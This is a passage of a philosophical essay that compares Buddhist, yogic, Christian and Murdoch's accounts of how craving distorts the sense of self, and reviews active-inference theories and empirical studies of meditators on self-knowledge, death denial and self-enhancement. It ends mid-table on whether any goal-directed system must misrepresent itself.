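The *Khemaka Suttaɱ*, a story from the Samyutta Nikaya translated by Bodhi (2000), complicates the third claim. Some senior monks send a messenger to ask Khemaka, a sick monk, whether he regards any part of his experience as a self. They mean the five aggregates into which Buddhists divide a person: the body, feeling, perception, volitional formations (such as intentions) and consciousness. Khemaka replies that he regards none of them as self or as belonging to a self.

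The senior monks conclude he must be an arahant, someone who has reached full liberation. Khemaka says he isn't, because the notion "I am" hasn't vanished in him, although he doesn't look at any of the aggregates and think "This I am". After the messenger has gone back and forth several times, Khemaka loses patience, asks for his staff and goes to explain himself in person.

He compares his "I am" to the scent of a lotus, which belongs to the flower rather than to its petals, stalk or pistils. In the same way, he still has a sense of "I am", though he can't find it in any one aggregate or apart from them. Similarly, people looking at an optical illusion can know that two lines are equally long and still see one as longer.

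On this account, a person can give up the belief in a self but keep the feeling of being one. A philosophy student might sincerely deny that selves exist and still feel personally insulted when her tutor criticises her essay. So asking people whether they believe in a self is a poor test of whether they have lost the feeling of being one.

Khemaka also suggests that the sense of "I am" can outlast the more obvious kinds of craving. He describes a monk who has given up the "five lower fetters", which include sensual desire and ill will. Such a monk would be free of the architect's resentment but would still have a residual conceit "I am" and a desire "I am". A note to Maurice Walshe's translation, also on Access to Insight, cites a subcommentary that attributes the remaining "I am" to clinging and conceit, since the monk no longer holds wrong views. This supports the second claim, because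 on this explanation craving helps sustain the sense of an owner after the belief in one has gone.

In the Khemaka Sutta, the monk Khemaka says that a monk can remove the last of the sense "I am" by watching each aggregate arise and pass away. He compares such a monk to a cloth that a laundryman has cleaned with lye or cow dung. The cloth still smells of what it was cleaned with until its owners store it in a scented box. Khemaka and sixty of the monks listening reach liberation during the talk.

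The third claim, that ending craving ends the distortion, risks becoming true by definition. Suppose a nun seems to have no cravings left but still feels that she is a lasting self. A Buddhist teacher could say that she must have some hidden desire "I am", and could say the same about anyone else in her position. No case could then count against the claim. Testing it would require measuring her craving without relying on whether she still felt like a self.

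### Vasubandhu's afflicted mind

Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the Yogacara school who lived in the fourth or fifth century, gave a more detailed explanation of why the sense of self is so persistent. Other Buddhists recognised six kinds of consciousness, one for each of the five senses and one for thoughts. Yogacara philosophers added two more.

Yogācāra Buddhist thinkers added two kinds of consciousness to earlier accounts of the mind. The first, the store consciousness, holds traces of past experiences, which they called "seeds" because they affect later experiences. In his *Thirty Verses*, Vasubandhu compares the store consciousness to a rushing stream. The second, the afflicted mind, depends on the store consciousness and mistakes it for a self, much as someone who sees a river from the same bridge every morning might think of it as one unchanging thing.

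According to Vasubandhu, four afflictions always accompany this mind: belief in a self, confusion about the self, pride in it and love of it. They are present even while the architect is absorbed in a drawing and isn't thinking about herself. This would explain why an argument against the self hardly changes how people feel, since it affects their conscious thoughts but not the afflicted mind. Vasubandhu says the afflicted mind is absent in an arahant, in a deep meditative state where ordinary mental activity stops, and on the "supramundane" path to liberation.

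Self-love is close to craving, so his theory fits the second claim. But he says only that the four afflictions occur together, and self-love and the belief in a self might do so because they share a cause. And if everybody has all four until a late stage of the path, ordinary people can't provide examples of one without the others.

### True selves and false ones

Patanjali's *Yoga Sutra*, a Sanskrit text from the first half of the first millennium, contains a list of mistakes very like one the Buddha gave. Patanjali describes five afflictions. The first is ignorance, which he defines as taking what is impermanent, impure, painful and not self to be permanent, pure, pleasant and self. The other four grow out of ignorance: "I-am-ness", attachment, aversion and clinging to life, which he says affects even the wise.

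Patanjali, however, believes that there is a true self, which he calls the seer, a pure awareness that witnesses everything the mind does. I-am-ness is the mistake of confusing the seer with the mind it sees through, much as someone at the cinema might forget that she is watching a film. In his view, the architect has a true self that is aware of her hurt feelings, but she is wrong to identify herself with them.

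He also puts the causes in a different order. Attachment follows pleasure and aversion follows pain, but both come from ignorance. Craving is therefore more a result of the false sense of self than its cause, and people end the confusion by learning to tell the seer from the mind. Giving up desires helps them do this but isn't enough.

In *Four Hundred Chapters on Love*, the seventh-century Christian monk Maximus the Confessor calls self-love, an irrational attachment to one's own body, the mother of the passions. He says that gluttony, greed and vanity come from it. He distinguishes a thing, the thought of the thing and the passion attached to the thought. For example, gold is a thing, remembering gold is a thought, and greed is a passion. He advises monks to separate the passion from the thought so that only the simple thought remains.

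Maximus would want the architect to keep thinking about her colleague's design, but without envy. This is close to the first claim and, if she succeeds, to the third. He doesn't accept the second as Buddhists mean it, because he believes that she has a real self, a soul created by God, and that self-love is a bad way of treating it.

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch made a similar argument without relying on God. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who is always polite to her son's wife but privately thinks her vulgar, noisy and childish. The older woman admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple, cheerful and youthful. Murdoch calls this patient, just and loving way of looking at someone "attention", a term she took from Simone Weil.

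The mother-in-law might also prefer to believe that her son has married well. Murdoch accepts that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, but intends the example as one of love and justice. Overcoming jealousy removes one source of bias, but a wish like this one may bias her instead. An outsider could check some of her new opinions, for example by seeing how the daughter-in-law treats her friends. It is less clear what evidence would settle whether the daughter-in-law is "noisy" or "cheerful".

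In another of Murdoch's examples, someone is brooding over her wounded pride when she sees a kestrel hovering outside the window. For a moment she thinks of nothing but the kestrel, and afterwards the injury seems less important. Khemaka would probably have said that her sense of "I am" had only subsided. Murdoch wants people to see that other individuals are as real as themselves, but she doesn't conclude that there is no self.

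| Source | What distorts | What people would find without the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Early Buddhist discourses | Craving, conceit and ignorance | Changing processes with no owner |
| Vasubandhu | The afflicted mind | A stream that nobody owns |
| Patanjali | Ignorance | A pure witness, separate from the mind |
| Maximus | Self-love | A created soul and a world that God made good |
| Murdoch | The selfish ego | Other people and things as they really are |

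Buddhists disagree about whether there is a self in nirvana, or liberation. According to Lotus Underground's *The Four Inversions*, followers of Mahayana, the broad movement that includes Yogacara, deny permanence, pleasure, self and purity in ordinary life but affirm all four in nirvana. That is not true of all Mahayana, but the *Nirvana Sutra* and some related texts do use the word "self" in this way. Other Buddhists explain such passages as encouragement for people who are frightened by the idea of no-self.

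These disagreements weaken a common argument for no-self, that people who examine their minds carefully enough discover it for themselves. Patanjali's followers also examined their minds carefully, and they reported finding a witnessing self. At least one group must have misinterpreted what it found. A defender could reply that both groups had stopped identifying with their bodies, thoughts and feelings, and disagreed only about what was left. That agreement is real, but it is hardly independent evidence, because Indian schools borrowed from one another and Patanjali's definition of ignorance is almost the same as the Buddha's list.

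### Craving that proves itself right

In a series of essays in 2020, the writer Kaj Sotala tried to explain craving and no-self without mysticism. He proposes that the brain has at least two kinds of motivation. Craving aims at getting good feelings or getting rid of bad ones, while other motives can aim at anything. For example, a person can go to the dentist because she wants healthy teeth, even while craving makes her want to stay home to avoid thinking about the drill.

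Sotala thinks that a craving works like a hypothesis, such as "I need this to be happy", and biases the mind towards evidence that supports it. Suppose a man is meditating and remembers that there is a biscuit on his desk. He tries to ignore it, but resisting is uncomfortable. When he finally eats the biscuit, the discomfort stops, which seems to prove that he needed it. But the craving had caused the discomfort, which would also have stopped if the craving had passed. If he gives in every time, he never finds this out.

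The man is right that eating the biscuit brought relief, but wrong about what would have happened if he hadn't eaten it. This mistake gives the first claim a mechanism that doesn't require the biscuit to look any different. If this explanation is right, he should stop believing that he needs the biscuit if he waits and pays attention to the craving often enough.

In Sotala's explanation of the second claim, craving depends on a sense of self and also strengthens it. A good or bad feeling triggers craving only if a person's self-model represents the feeling as her own. That is why someone who longs for a prize feels little when she imagines a stranger winning one. The craving then leads her to make plans, which have to represent where she is now and where she wants to be, and this strengthens her sense of being a particular person who wants something. If she is attracted to a man who likes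 musicians, for example, she may start to see herself mainly as someone who plays the guitar. When she gets hungry and goes to find lunch, a different self-image replaces that one.

Some of the evidence comes from Sotala's own experience. Once, during an icy shower, his sense of self seemed to disappear for a while. The cold felt as intense as before, but he no longer felt any need to escape it. His theory predicts this, but he already knew a good deal about meditation, and a single report can't show whether losing the sense of self removed the craving or the other way round.

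Sotala compared suffering to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and a person's experience switches back and forth between them. In his theory, the brain similarly struggles to reconcile "I am in pain" with "I am not in pain", which craving requires to be true. Readers raised several objections. One was that binocular rivalry doesn't hurt, and Sotala agreed that this counted against the theory as he had described it.

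Another reader said that a stranger being wrong on the internet can make people miserable without their thinking about themselves. Sotala replied that the stranger's mistake gives them an urge to argue, that resisting the urge feels bad, and that they crave relief from this feeling. The reader thought these steps unnecessary, because an urge already includes wanting to act on it. Sotala's reply also makes his theory harder to refute, since almost any distress could involve a hidden craving for relief. His better argument is that some meditators report feeling an urge with no need to act on it, which the reader's view has trouble explaining.

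A third possibility, which Sotala accepted might be true, is that craving is just a strong form of ordinary wanting. If so, nobody could get rid of craving without affecting their other motives, and the third claim would become the more modest one that people see more clearly when they want things less strongly.

Sotala doubts that anyone can eliminate craving completely, and he describes a danger in reducing it. Expert meditators have sometimes ignored severe pain that should have sent them to a doctor. They may no longer have wished for the pain to stop, but they misjudged what it meant for their health or failed to ask. Losing a craving can therefore remove a person's motive to find out the truth as well as a motive for self-deception.

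### A self that keeps track of control

Other theorists explain the sense of self within active inference, the theory in which an agent's goals take the form of predictions. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, start from the body's need to stay within healthy limits. Animals react when they get too hot, but they also move into the shade beforehand. To choose between such actions, an animal needs some idea of what it wants and what it can do. Deane and colleagues propose that the sense of self is an estimate of how well one can bring about the states one needs.

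In their model, feelings are part of the estimate. A person expects the gap between what she wants and what she senses to close at a certain rate, and she feels good when it closes faster and bad when it closes more slowly. For example, a violinist who keeps failing at a difficult piece gets frustrated, loses confidence in her approach and switches to an easier piece. She keeps her general sense that she can run her life, because it depends on her record in many situations.

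Deane and colleagues use the model to compare two ways of losing the sense of self. In depersonalization, people feel detached from themselves, often with great distress. The writer Gracie Lofthouse, whom they quote, was 15 and on a train when her memories and feelings suddenly seemed to belong to someone else. Torture is one of the most reliable causes. Deane and colleagues suggest that when nothing a victim does reduces the pain, she eventually concludes that she can't control anything, and her feelings and sense of self shut down.

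A meditator might lose her sense of self in a very different way. Suppose her nose itches and she watches the itch without scratching. Her wish for it to stop gradually weakens, and she learns that an unpleasant feeling need not lead to action. She also begins to experience the unpleasantness as a signal produced by her mind rather than as a fact about the itch. Deane and colleagues follow Metzinger in calling this a change from "transparent" to "opaque". Because itches and urges come and go while she does nothing, she stops treating them as part of herself.

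The torture victim loses control and feeling, while the meditator gains control and still feels. This distinction is useful because it offers a reason why one experience is terrible and the other peaceful. But if the sense of self is an estimate of control, a meditator who gains control should feel more like a self. Deane and colleagues use the change from transparent to opaque to explain why she feels less like one. Without a separate way to measure that change, they could explain a weaker sense of self by either a loss or a gain of control.

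The model supports part of the second claim, that feelings are linked to the sense of self, but it gives less support to the idea that craving produces a false self. For that idea, Deane and colleagues draw on Buddhist teaching, which they connect to the model by treating craving as the urgency of feelings that are still transparent. Much of the self-model they describe could be accurate. The violinist can play the easier piece, and her estimate is wrong only if she takes it to describe a single, unchanging owner.

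### When feeling selfless is the mistake

In 2020, Jakub Limanowski and Karl Friston asked how anyone could have an experience without a self and report it afterwards. In active inference, an agent that plans has to work out which states of the world it can control. They count this as a basic kind of self-modelling, and they include attention among the things an agent can control. A meditator who keeps her attention on her breath is therefore still using a self-model, even if she feels that she has no self.

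They suggest two ways her experience could diverge from the self-model she is using. In "self-flattening", she stops planning far into the past and future. They doubt this fully explains the experience, because self-flattening should make her less conscious overall and leave her with poor memories of it, but people often describe such experiences vividly. In "self-attenuation", she gives less weight to evidence about herself.

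People briefly discount sensory evidence about their bodies whenever they move. To lift a resting arm, the brain has to discount the signals that the arm is still, which would otherwise override its prediction that the arm will rise. Limanowski and Friston propose that something similar happens on a larger scale in selfless experiences, when a person discounts so much of the evidence that she is an agent that her conscious self-model changes. They describe this change as a "false" update.

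On this account, the meditator's sense of having no self is the distorted one. This can still be compatible with the Buddhist view if the two concern different things. She would be wrong to conclude that nothing in her is directing her attention, but she could still be right that there is no lasting owner behind it, just as an autopilot can track an aeroplane's position without being a passenger.

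Limanowski and Friston's theory doesn't give craving any special role, so it has little bearing on the first two claims. It does raise a problem for the third. If a person can lose the sense of self by ignoring evidence, then losing it doesn't prove that she now sees more accurately. To judge whether she does, a teacher would need to know what she had stopped noticing.

### Translating a doctrine and testing it

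A sceptic could object that these theories only restate Buddhist teaching in terms of neuroscience and probability. If a theorist starts with the doctrine that craving sustains the self and then renames craving as an overconfident prediction, concluding that overconfident predictions sustain the self provides no evidence for the doctrine.

The objection has some force. Deane and colleagues call their account "a theoretical proposal", and neither they nor Sotala, Limanowski and Friston ran experiments to test these ideas. Theorists' own meditation can also influence their theories. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, the cognitive scientist Laukkonen says that he and Shamil Chandaria drew on their practice when they wrote a related theory of consciousness with Friston. If meditators' experiences help to produce a theory, those experiences can't count as independent support for it.

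The feeling that such experiences are true is weak evidence that they are. Laukkonen reports producing false feelings of insight in half a dozen experiments, and says that people who have such a feeling may believe unrelated information presented at the same moment. A meditator who suddenly "sees" that she has no self may be right, but the force of the insight isn't a good reason to think so.

Giuseppe Pagnoni and Wendy Hasenkamp, writing for the Mind & Life Institute, warn against simple parallels between Buddhism and theories of prediction, though they think some are worth exploring. When what a person senses doesn't match what she expects, they explain, she can either revise her expectation or act to confirm it. If she remembers an important email, she would normally get up and write it, which fulfills her expectation of being at her computer. But if she is meditating and has to sit still,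 she can only let the expectation go. They suggest that regular practice might make people more ready to revise their beliefs in general.

Their account also suggests a limit to the third claim. Illusions arise when strong expectations meet ambiguous evidence, but people also combine expectations with evidence when they see things correctly. A person with no cravings would still need expectations, so she could still mistake a rope for a snake.

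Translating a contemplative doctrine into a scientific theory can be useful if it leads to more specific predictions than the original doctrine. Sotala's theory implies that if people come to see a pain as separate from themselves, it should bother them less without feeling any weaker. Deane and colleagues' model implies that people with depersonalization and experienced meditators should differ in how strongly they feel things and how much control they believe they have, even if they describe the loss of self in the same words. If Limanowski and Friston are right, people who say they have no self should still show signs of directing their attention. Laukkonen expects lasting changes in advanced meditators to be hard to detect, because they still need a working model of the world, but thinks they might change their minds more readily given new information.

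Confirming these predictions would not directly show whether craving produces the sense of an owner. An experimenter would have to vary people's craving and see whether their sense of self changed. She could ask a randomly chosen half of a group to skip lunch, show everyone pictures of food, and then measure how strongly they felt that their experiences were happening to them. If the hungry people felt this more strongly, craving could be the reason, but so could discomfort or paying more attention to their stomachs. She would need a third group with an equally distracting sensation that they had no wish to change, such as a gentle vibration against the stomach.

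## What studies of meditators show

If craving distorts how people see themselves and meditation weakens craving, people who learn to meditate should come to see themselves more accurately. Self-reports aren't enough to show this, because a meditator who says she has become humbler may only have learned that her teachers value humility.

A good test would compare what people believe about themselves with a fact. An experimenter could randomly assign half of a group of architects to a meditation course and the other half to something equally absorbing and sociable, such as a choir. Before and after, each architect would predict how a panel that didn't know who had drawn what would rank her latest design out of ten. The experimenter would also have to check that the course hadn't simply made everyone more modest:

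| | True rank | Prediction before | After, if the course improves accuracy | After, if it only adds modesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vain architect | 6th | 3rd | 5th | 5th |
| Diffident architect | 4th | 5th | 4th | 7th |

The vain architect improves by the same amount either way. Only the diffident one shows which kind of course it was.

Few studies of meditators come close to this design. Most rely on self-reports or compare people who already meditate with people who don't.

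### Heartbeats, memories and swapped photographs

Many meditators spend hours attending to sensations in their bodies, and researchers can test how accurately they perceive some of them. In 2008, Sahib Khalsa and colleagues tested how well experienced Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini meditators could detect their heartbeats at rest. The meditators did no better than non-meditators of similar age and build, but they rated their performance higher and found the task easier.

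So the meditators overestimated themselves at something close to what they had trained. This may not have been wishful, since anyone who has practised noticing her body for years has a reason to expect to do well. A resting heartbeat is also hard to feel, and meditators more often attend to their breath. But when Khalsa and colleagues used a drug to make people's hearts beat harder, in a 2020 study, meditators again had no advantage. A 2019 meta-analysis by Isaac Treves and colleagues, covering 15 studies of mindfulness and various tests of bodily awareness, did find an advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation, though a few unpublished studies that found no advantage could have cancelled it out.

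Other researchers have tested whether meditators know when they are right. In a 2014 randomised experiment, Benjamin Baird and colleagues had people rate their confidence in each answer on tests of memory and perception. After two weeks of meditation training, people's confidence more accurately distinguished their right answers from wrong ones on the memory test, but not on the perception test. In 2019, Carlos Schmidt and colleagues found no such improvement after training in observing one's thoughts, and a decline after training in observing one's body.

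Even Baird's positive result doesn't show that meditators flatter themselves less. Suppose two people each get six out of ten questions right. The first is 95 per cent sure of each right answer and 85 per cent sure of each wrong one. Her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones, yet she expects to get about nine right. The second is 60 per cent sure of every answer. His confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but he correctly expects to get six right.

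*Reducing Choice-Blindness?* comes closer to testing self-knowledge because it uses the photograph trick, in which people defend a choice they never made. Experienced meditators were more likely than other people to notice at least one of the swapped photographs. They may have had better access to their reasons, as some researchers believe, but they may also have looked at the faces more carefully. The meditators had also chosen to meditate, so the difference may exist because attentive people are more likely to take it up.

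Randomised trials of reasoning and prejudice are less encouraging. In *A randomised active-controlled trial to examine the effects of an online mindfulness intervention*, some students learned mindfulness and others did a sham meditation. The mindfulness group improved somewhat on a test of critical thinking, but no more than the sham group did, and neither group got better at avoiding common errors of judgement. The sham meditation matters because most earlier studies that reported benefits for related skills had no comparison of this kind.

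*Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression* reports two trials in which stereotypes affected people's decisions more after short training in mindful breathing and less after short training in relaxation. The researchers had expected meditation to help. They suggest that it may have made people more aware of themselves as members of a group. These were brief exercises for beginners, so the results are limited evidence about the effects of years of practice.

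### Feeling better about oneself after yoga

Psychologists have a reason to expect yoga and meditation to inflate the ego, although teachers often say that practice quiets it. According to the self-centrality principle, practising a skill makes it more important to a person's idea of herself, and people tend to flatter themselves about what is important to them.

Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested these competing predictions in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*. They followed 93 yoga students in Germany for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks, questioning them sometimes just after practice and sometimes when they hadn't practised. The yoga students compared their skills with the average classmate's. Participants also rated their self-esteem and responded to statements such as "I will be well known for the good deeds I will have done", which measure a tendency to see oneself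 as exceptionally caring. Scores were higher after practice in both experiments, apparently because practice had become more central to how people saw themselves.

In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, Thomas Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in Canada. Self-enhancement rose again, but the evidence for the explanation was weaker. The effect on self-centrality didn't clearly reappear in either experiment, although it was strong when the researchers pooled the old and new data. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, records the outcome as mixed.

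Critics doubt that these questionnaires measure an inflated ego. *How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?* (2019) objects to the definition of a quiet ego and the choice of scales. Loy, Clemens and Reese (2022) explain in *Mind–Body Practice Is Related to Pro-environmental Engagement* that the critics see no reason why a contented practitioner should disagree with "I take a positive attitude toward myself". Someone who expects to be known for her good deeds may be thinking of the deeds rather than the fame. A yoga class might also put participants in a good mood that raises all their scores, or participants might guess what the researchers hoped to find.

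Loy and colleagues compared 211 people in Germany who practised yoga or meditation with 190 who did neither. Self-esteem was the same in both groups. Practitioners were more confident that they could improve the world, but they were also kinder to themselves about their failings and identified more with humanity as a whole. This is compatible with Gebauer's findings, since a lift in self-esteem after each class could fade by the next morning. The comparison can't show what practice caused, because the practitioners had chosen to practise.

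None of these studies tested whether people's ratings of themselves were accurate. If a student places herself higher in the class after a session than on her day off, and her skill hasn't changed, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, but it could be the lower one. Many students can also have good grounds for thinking they are above average, as many drivers do. The results count against the popular idea that practice makes people think less highly of themselves, but they don't show whether it makes people's opinions of themselves more accurate.

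### Death and one's own face

That they will die is a fact about themselves that people have good reason to wish were false. Everyone knows it, but some psychologists think people automatically avoid the thought.

In *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat* (2019), Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues looked for signs of this in the brain. Their 24 participants (according to Live Science) lay in a scanner that recorded their brains' magnetic activity. They saw a word on a screen that was either related to death or merely unpleasant. Below it, they saw the same face three to six times, either their own or a stranger's, and then a half-and-half blend of the two. They only had to press a button if a face wore sunglasses.

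When something breaks a pattern, the brain usually responds more strongly to it than to what came before. Here this mismatch response appeared about a quarter of a second after the blended face. It appeared when a stranger's face was paired with a death word, and when either the stranger's face or the participant's own was paired with an unpleasant word. But the researchers couldn't detect it when the participant's own face followed a death word, which they took to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to other people. In a separate experiment, death words also affected how people judged videos of faces that gradually changed between their own and someone else's.

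In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025), Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues then tested 38 experienced insight meditators. They had preregistered the prediction that the meditators' brains would be less defensive. The meditators did show a mismatch response when their own faces appeared with death words, and the researchers called this acceptance of death. Meditators who showed more of it also tended to describe losing their sense of self as more pleasant.

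A third study used the same task with 50 people who had taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, 58 times on average. Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, expected these people to resemble the meditators, but they resembled the original participants. The table gives the size of their mismatch response relative to how much people varied:

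| What the ayahuasca users saw | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death word, stranger's face | 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.87 |
| Unpleasant word, own face | 0.46 | 0.16 to 0.75 |
| Death word, own face | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.47 |

The last interval runs from no response to one as large as the response in the row above, so "weaker" describes the result better than "absent". When the researchers put the groups on a common scale, the meditators' response to their own face with a death word was 0.54 standard deviations larger than the ayahuasca users' (interval 0.11 to 0.99). The groups' responses differed only in that condition. However, the groups took part at different times and had not been assigned to meditate or to drink ayahuasca.

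The ayahuasca users also reported much less fear of death than the original participants and somewhat less than the meditators. By self-report they were the group most accepting of death, but on the brain measure they resembled people who had neither meditated nor used ayahuasca, so at least one of the two measures must be incomplete.

The brain measure can show that a death word changes how people process their own face, but not that anyone believes she will live forever. A weak response could also have other explanations, such as a person being briefly distracted by reading "coffin" above her own picture. The researchers checked for this, and people spotted more than 96 per cent of the sunglasses in every condition. But sunglasses are so easy to spot that a slightly distracted person would see them too.

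If the measure reflected denial, it should be related to other signs of denial. Among the ayahuasca users, people with a stronger marker reported less acceptance of death (a correlation of −0.30), but the marker was unrelated to their fear or anxiety about it. The first study found a link between the marker and slow answers to questions about death, but that link didn't reappear. None of the correlations would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number tested.

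The strongest reason for caution comes from the researchers' own report to a funder, *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*. During the Covid pandemic, they also tested 50 people who had never meditated and found that the marker of denial had disappeared in this group too. They concluded that prolonged fear had broken down people's defences. The loss of the marker could therefore mean peaceful acceptance in one group and terror in another, and the marker alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

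The meditators also may not have accepted death in the usual sense. On a scale from −100 (certain that consciousness ends at death) to 100 (certain that it continues), their median answer was 80. Believing that consciousness continues might be enough to make anyone calmer about a death word. This belief can't be the whole explanation, because the ayahuasca users' median was 90, but meditation might work only when combined with it.

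People can also be open to thoughts of death without accepting no-self. In *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, long-term Sufi meditators produced more death-related words than non-meditators after a reminder of death, an average of 0.75 compared with 0.33. Sufis are Muslims, and Islam teaches that the soul survives death. But the difference was less than half a word per person, and people who often contemplate death may simply think of such words more easily.

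### What a report of selflessness is worth

A meditator who comes home from a ten-day retreat and says she found no self is probably sincere. But she had spent those days hearing that there was no self to find, and her teachers had told her which experiences counted as progress and given her the words to describe them. If she stopped noticing where her body ended for an hour, a Buddhist teacher might help her see this as no-self, and a follower of Patanjali as pure awareness.

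Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators for *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*. The most common view, held by 40 per cent, was that consciousness survives death. Many of them believed this because they had experienced awareness as something non-physical that endures. Only 6.7 per cent thought that consciousness ends, compared with 23 per cent of the general population. Buddhists can believe in rebirth without believing in a self, but an awareness that endures is much closer to what Patanjali described than to a stream with no owner, so long practice evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

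Long-term practitioners are also a self-selected group. Suppose 100 people take up meditation and 20 of them have an experience of selflessness. Most of the 20 are impressed by it, and 15 are still meditating ten years later, along with 16 of the other 80. If a researcher then interviews these 31 people, 48 per cent will report the experience, though only 20 per cent of the original group had it.

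Brain recordings can help show that something happened during meditation. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations in the Posterior Medial Cortex*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues had 46 long-term meditators suspend their sense of being an embodied self, interviewed them closely about it, and found that one brain rhythm weakened. This is a considerable advance on the early studies, which had 12 participants (Bownds, 2026). But Bownds warns that such a change doesn't establish that the self-model has dissolved, because the same brain regions and rhythms do many other things. Even a perfect match between brain activity and report would show only that the meditator really felt selfless, just as brain activity underlying a phantom limb shows that the patient feels the limb, not that it exists.

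People's stated views about the self may also have little effect on their other attitudes. In 2018, Shaun Nichols and colleagues compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most firmly that a person has a continuing self, but they were the most afraid of death and the least willing to give up time from their own lives so that a stranger could live longer. The monastics weren't experienced meditators, so a Buddhist could reply, as Khemaka might have, that they had changed their opinions without losing the feeling of "I am".

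### When losing the sense of self is distressing

Jared Lindahl and Willoughby Britton have interviewed dozens of Western Buddhist meditators who had difficult or unexpected experiences. Some no longer felt that their thoughts, bodies or actions belonged to them. A few welcomed this, but others were frightened or struggled to work and look after themselves. Lindahl and Britton report that people whose sense of self had weakened more tended to be more impaired in daily life (cited in Finnigan, 2025, *Self-related processing removal or revision?*). Because the researchers sought out people with difficulties, their interviews can't show how common such difficulties are.

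These meditators' reports make it harder to use peace of mind as evidence of insight. A teacher may say that a student who loses her sense of self and becomes serene has seen the truth, but that one who loses it and panics has misunderstood or is ill. A teacher who sorts experiences this way will find that insight always brings peace, whatever the facts about the self. If there really is no owner of experience, finding this out might be horrible, so the meditators' distress doesn't prove that they were mistaken.

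### Sharf's critique

Robert Sharf, a historian of Buddhism, questions whether Buddhist doctrine rests on meditative experience. In *Buddhist Modernism and the Rhetoric of Meditative Experience* (1995), he argues that the great Buddhist meditation manuals are mostly works of scholarship. Their writers organised inherited teachings about what a meditator ought to experience, and seldom claimed to report their own experiences. Sharf attributes much of the idea that Buddhism is founded on personal experience to nineteenth- and twentieth-century reformers, who had absorbed Western ideas about religion and wanted to show that Buddhism was compatible with science.

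Sharf adds that meditators can't agree on what their terms refer to. Modern teachers in South and Southeast Asia have disputed whether a rival's students had reached a particular stage or merely fallen into a trance. Sharf thinks that if the name of a stage picked out an experience anyone could recognise on having it, such disputes should be easier to settle. He concludes that these terms often serve to establish a teacher's authority. In a later essay, he compares reports of religious experience with reports of alien abduction. People who report abductions may be sincere and tell similar stories, but few of us conclude that aliens took them.

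Janet Gyatso replied in 1999 that Sharf's history doesn't fit Tibet, where Buddhists wrote about meditative experiences, including their own, long before any Western influence. One could also argue that disagreement over what to call an experience doesn't show that the experience didn't happen, just as doctors can disagree about whether a headache is a migraine without doubting that the patient is in pain.

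Laukkonen's defence is more ambitious. He thinks scientists can't keep their own experience out of their work and should be open about how they use it. To test such experience, he recommends checking whether detailed moment-to-moment descriptions of it, brain recordings and a computational model all agree. If they did, it would be hard to argue that meditators' reports don't refer to anything.

Agreement among the three methods would still not settle what the reports are evidence for. All three would describe an experience of selflessness, and they could agree even if the selflessness were an illusion. To answer the comparison with alien abduction, a defender would need a case where meditators discovered something about their own minds that others could confirm by another method. Meditators' detection of swapped photographs is a modest example, but the heartbeat results point the other way.

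### A kinder self-image instead of no self

Mindfulness-based courses seem to reduce anxiety, depression and stress, and Finnigan cites several meta-analyses that found this. The founders of the best-known courses, which usually last eight weeks, credit the Buddha's advice not to cling to anything as "I, me, or mine". On this view, a woman who learns to watch the thought "I'm useless" without taking it to be part of her will suffer less from it.

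Britton and Lindahl doubt this explanation. According to Finnigan, they argue that nobody has shown that the benefits come from a general weakening of the sense of self, but that there is good evidence that some of them come from people's beliefs about themselves changing from negative to positive. The woman ends the course thinking "I'm all right", which is as much a thought about herself as the old one.

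Other findings fit this. In Gebauer's experiments, the more favourable self-ratings statistically accounted for the improvement in well-being after practice. *The role of decentering and self-compassion in self-esteem regulation* reports higher self-esteem among people with meditation experience. It also reports that a single guided session made people both kinder to themselves and better able to step back from their thoughts, so both explanations could be partly right.

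*Preventing Depression through Selflessness* (2026) describes a randomised trial designed to separate them. Its 147 participants included a group who practised focusing attention and another who practised self-inquiry, a form of meditation that examines the sense of self directly. The trial tests whether selflessness accounts for changes in depressive symptoms, unhelpful attitudes and reactions to threats to one's identity. A positive result would support the founders' explanation, but it wouldn't show that selfless people see themselves more accurately, because none of those outcomes measures accuracy.

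Finnigan argues that Britton and Lindahl have refuted only one reading of no-self. Thanissaro Bhikkhu treats a self as something people keep making, which can be useful for a while, and the philosopher Mark Siderits treats it as a convenient way of talking. A teacher who held either view could encourage a student to replace "I'm useless" with "I can learn this" without claiming that either thought described a lasting self. Both views are compatible with the evidence, but if a kinder self-image can produce the benefits of these courses on its own, their success is no longer a reason to believe in no-self.

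A kinder self-image can be more or less accurate, depending on where a person starts. Suppose two teachers each give ten lessons, six of which go well. One teacher is depressed and thinks only three of hers went well, while the other correctly thinks six did. After a mindfulness course, each raises her estimate by three. The first teacher's estimate is now correct, but the second now believes that nine of her lessons went well. Both feel better, so a well-being questionnaire would show improvement in both.

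## Whether every goal-directed system distorts its self-model

IQ tests, job rankings and mindfulness courses can each leave some people with a false opinion of themselves. A much stronger claim is that anything with goals must have a false picture of itself. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A system with limited resources represents only what serves its goals.
2. Representations selected in this way are inaccurate.
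3. The system represents itself by the same means as everything else.
4. So its self-model is inaccurate.

"Inaccurate" could mean several things here. Suppose a waiter can safely carry four plates at a time:

| His self-model is | What he believes |
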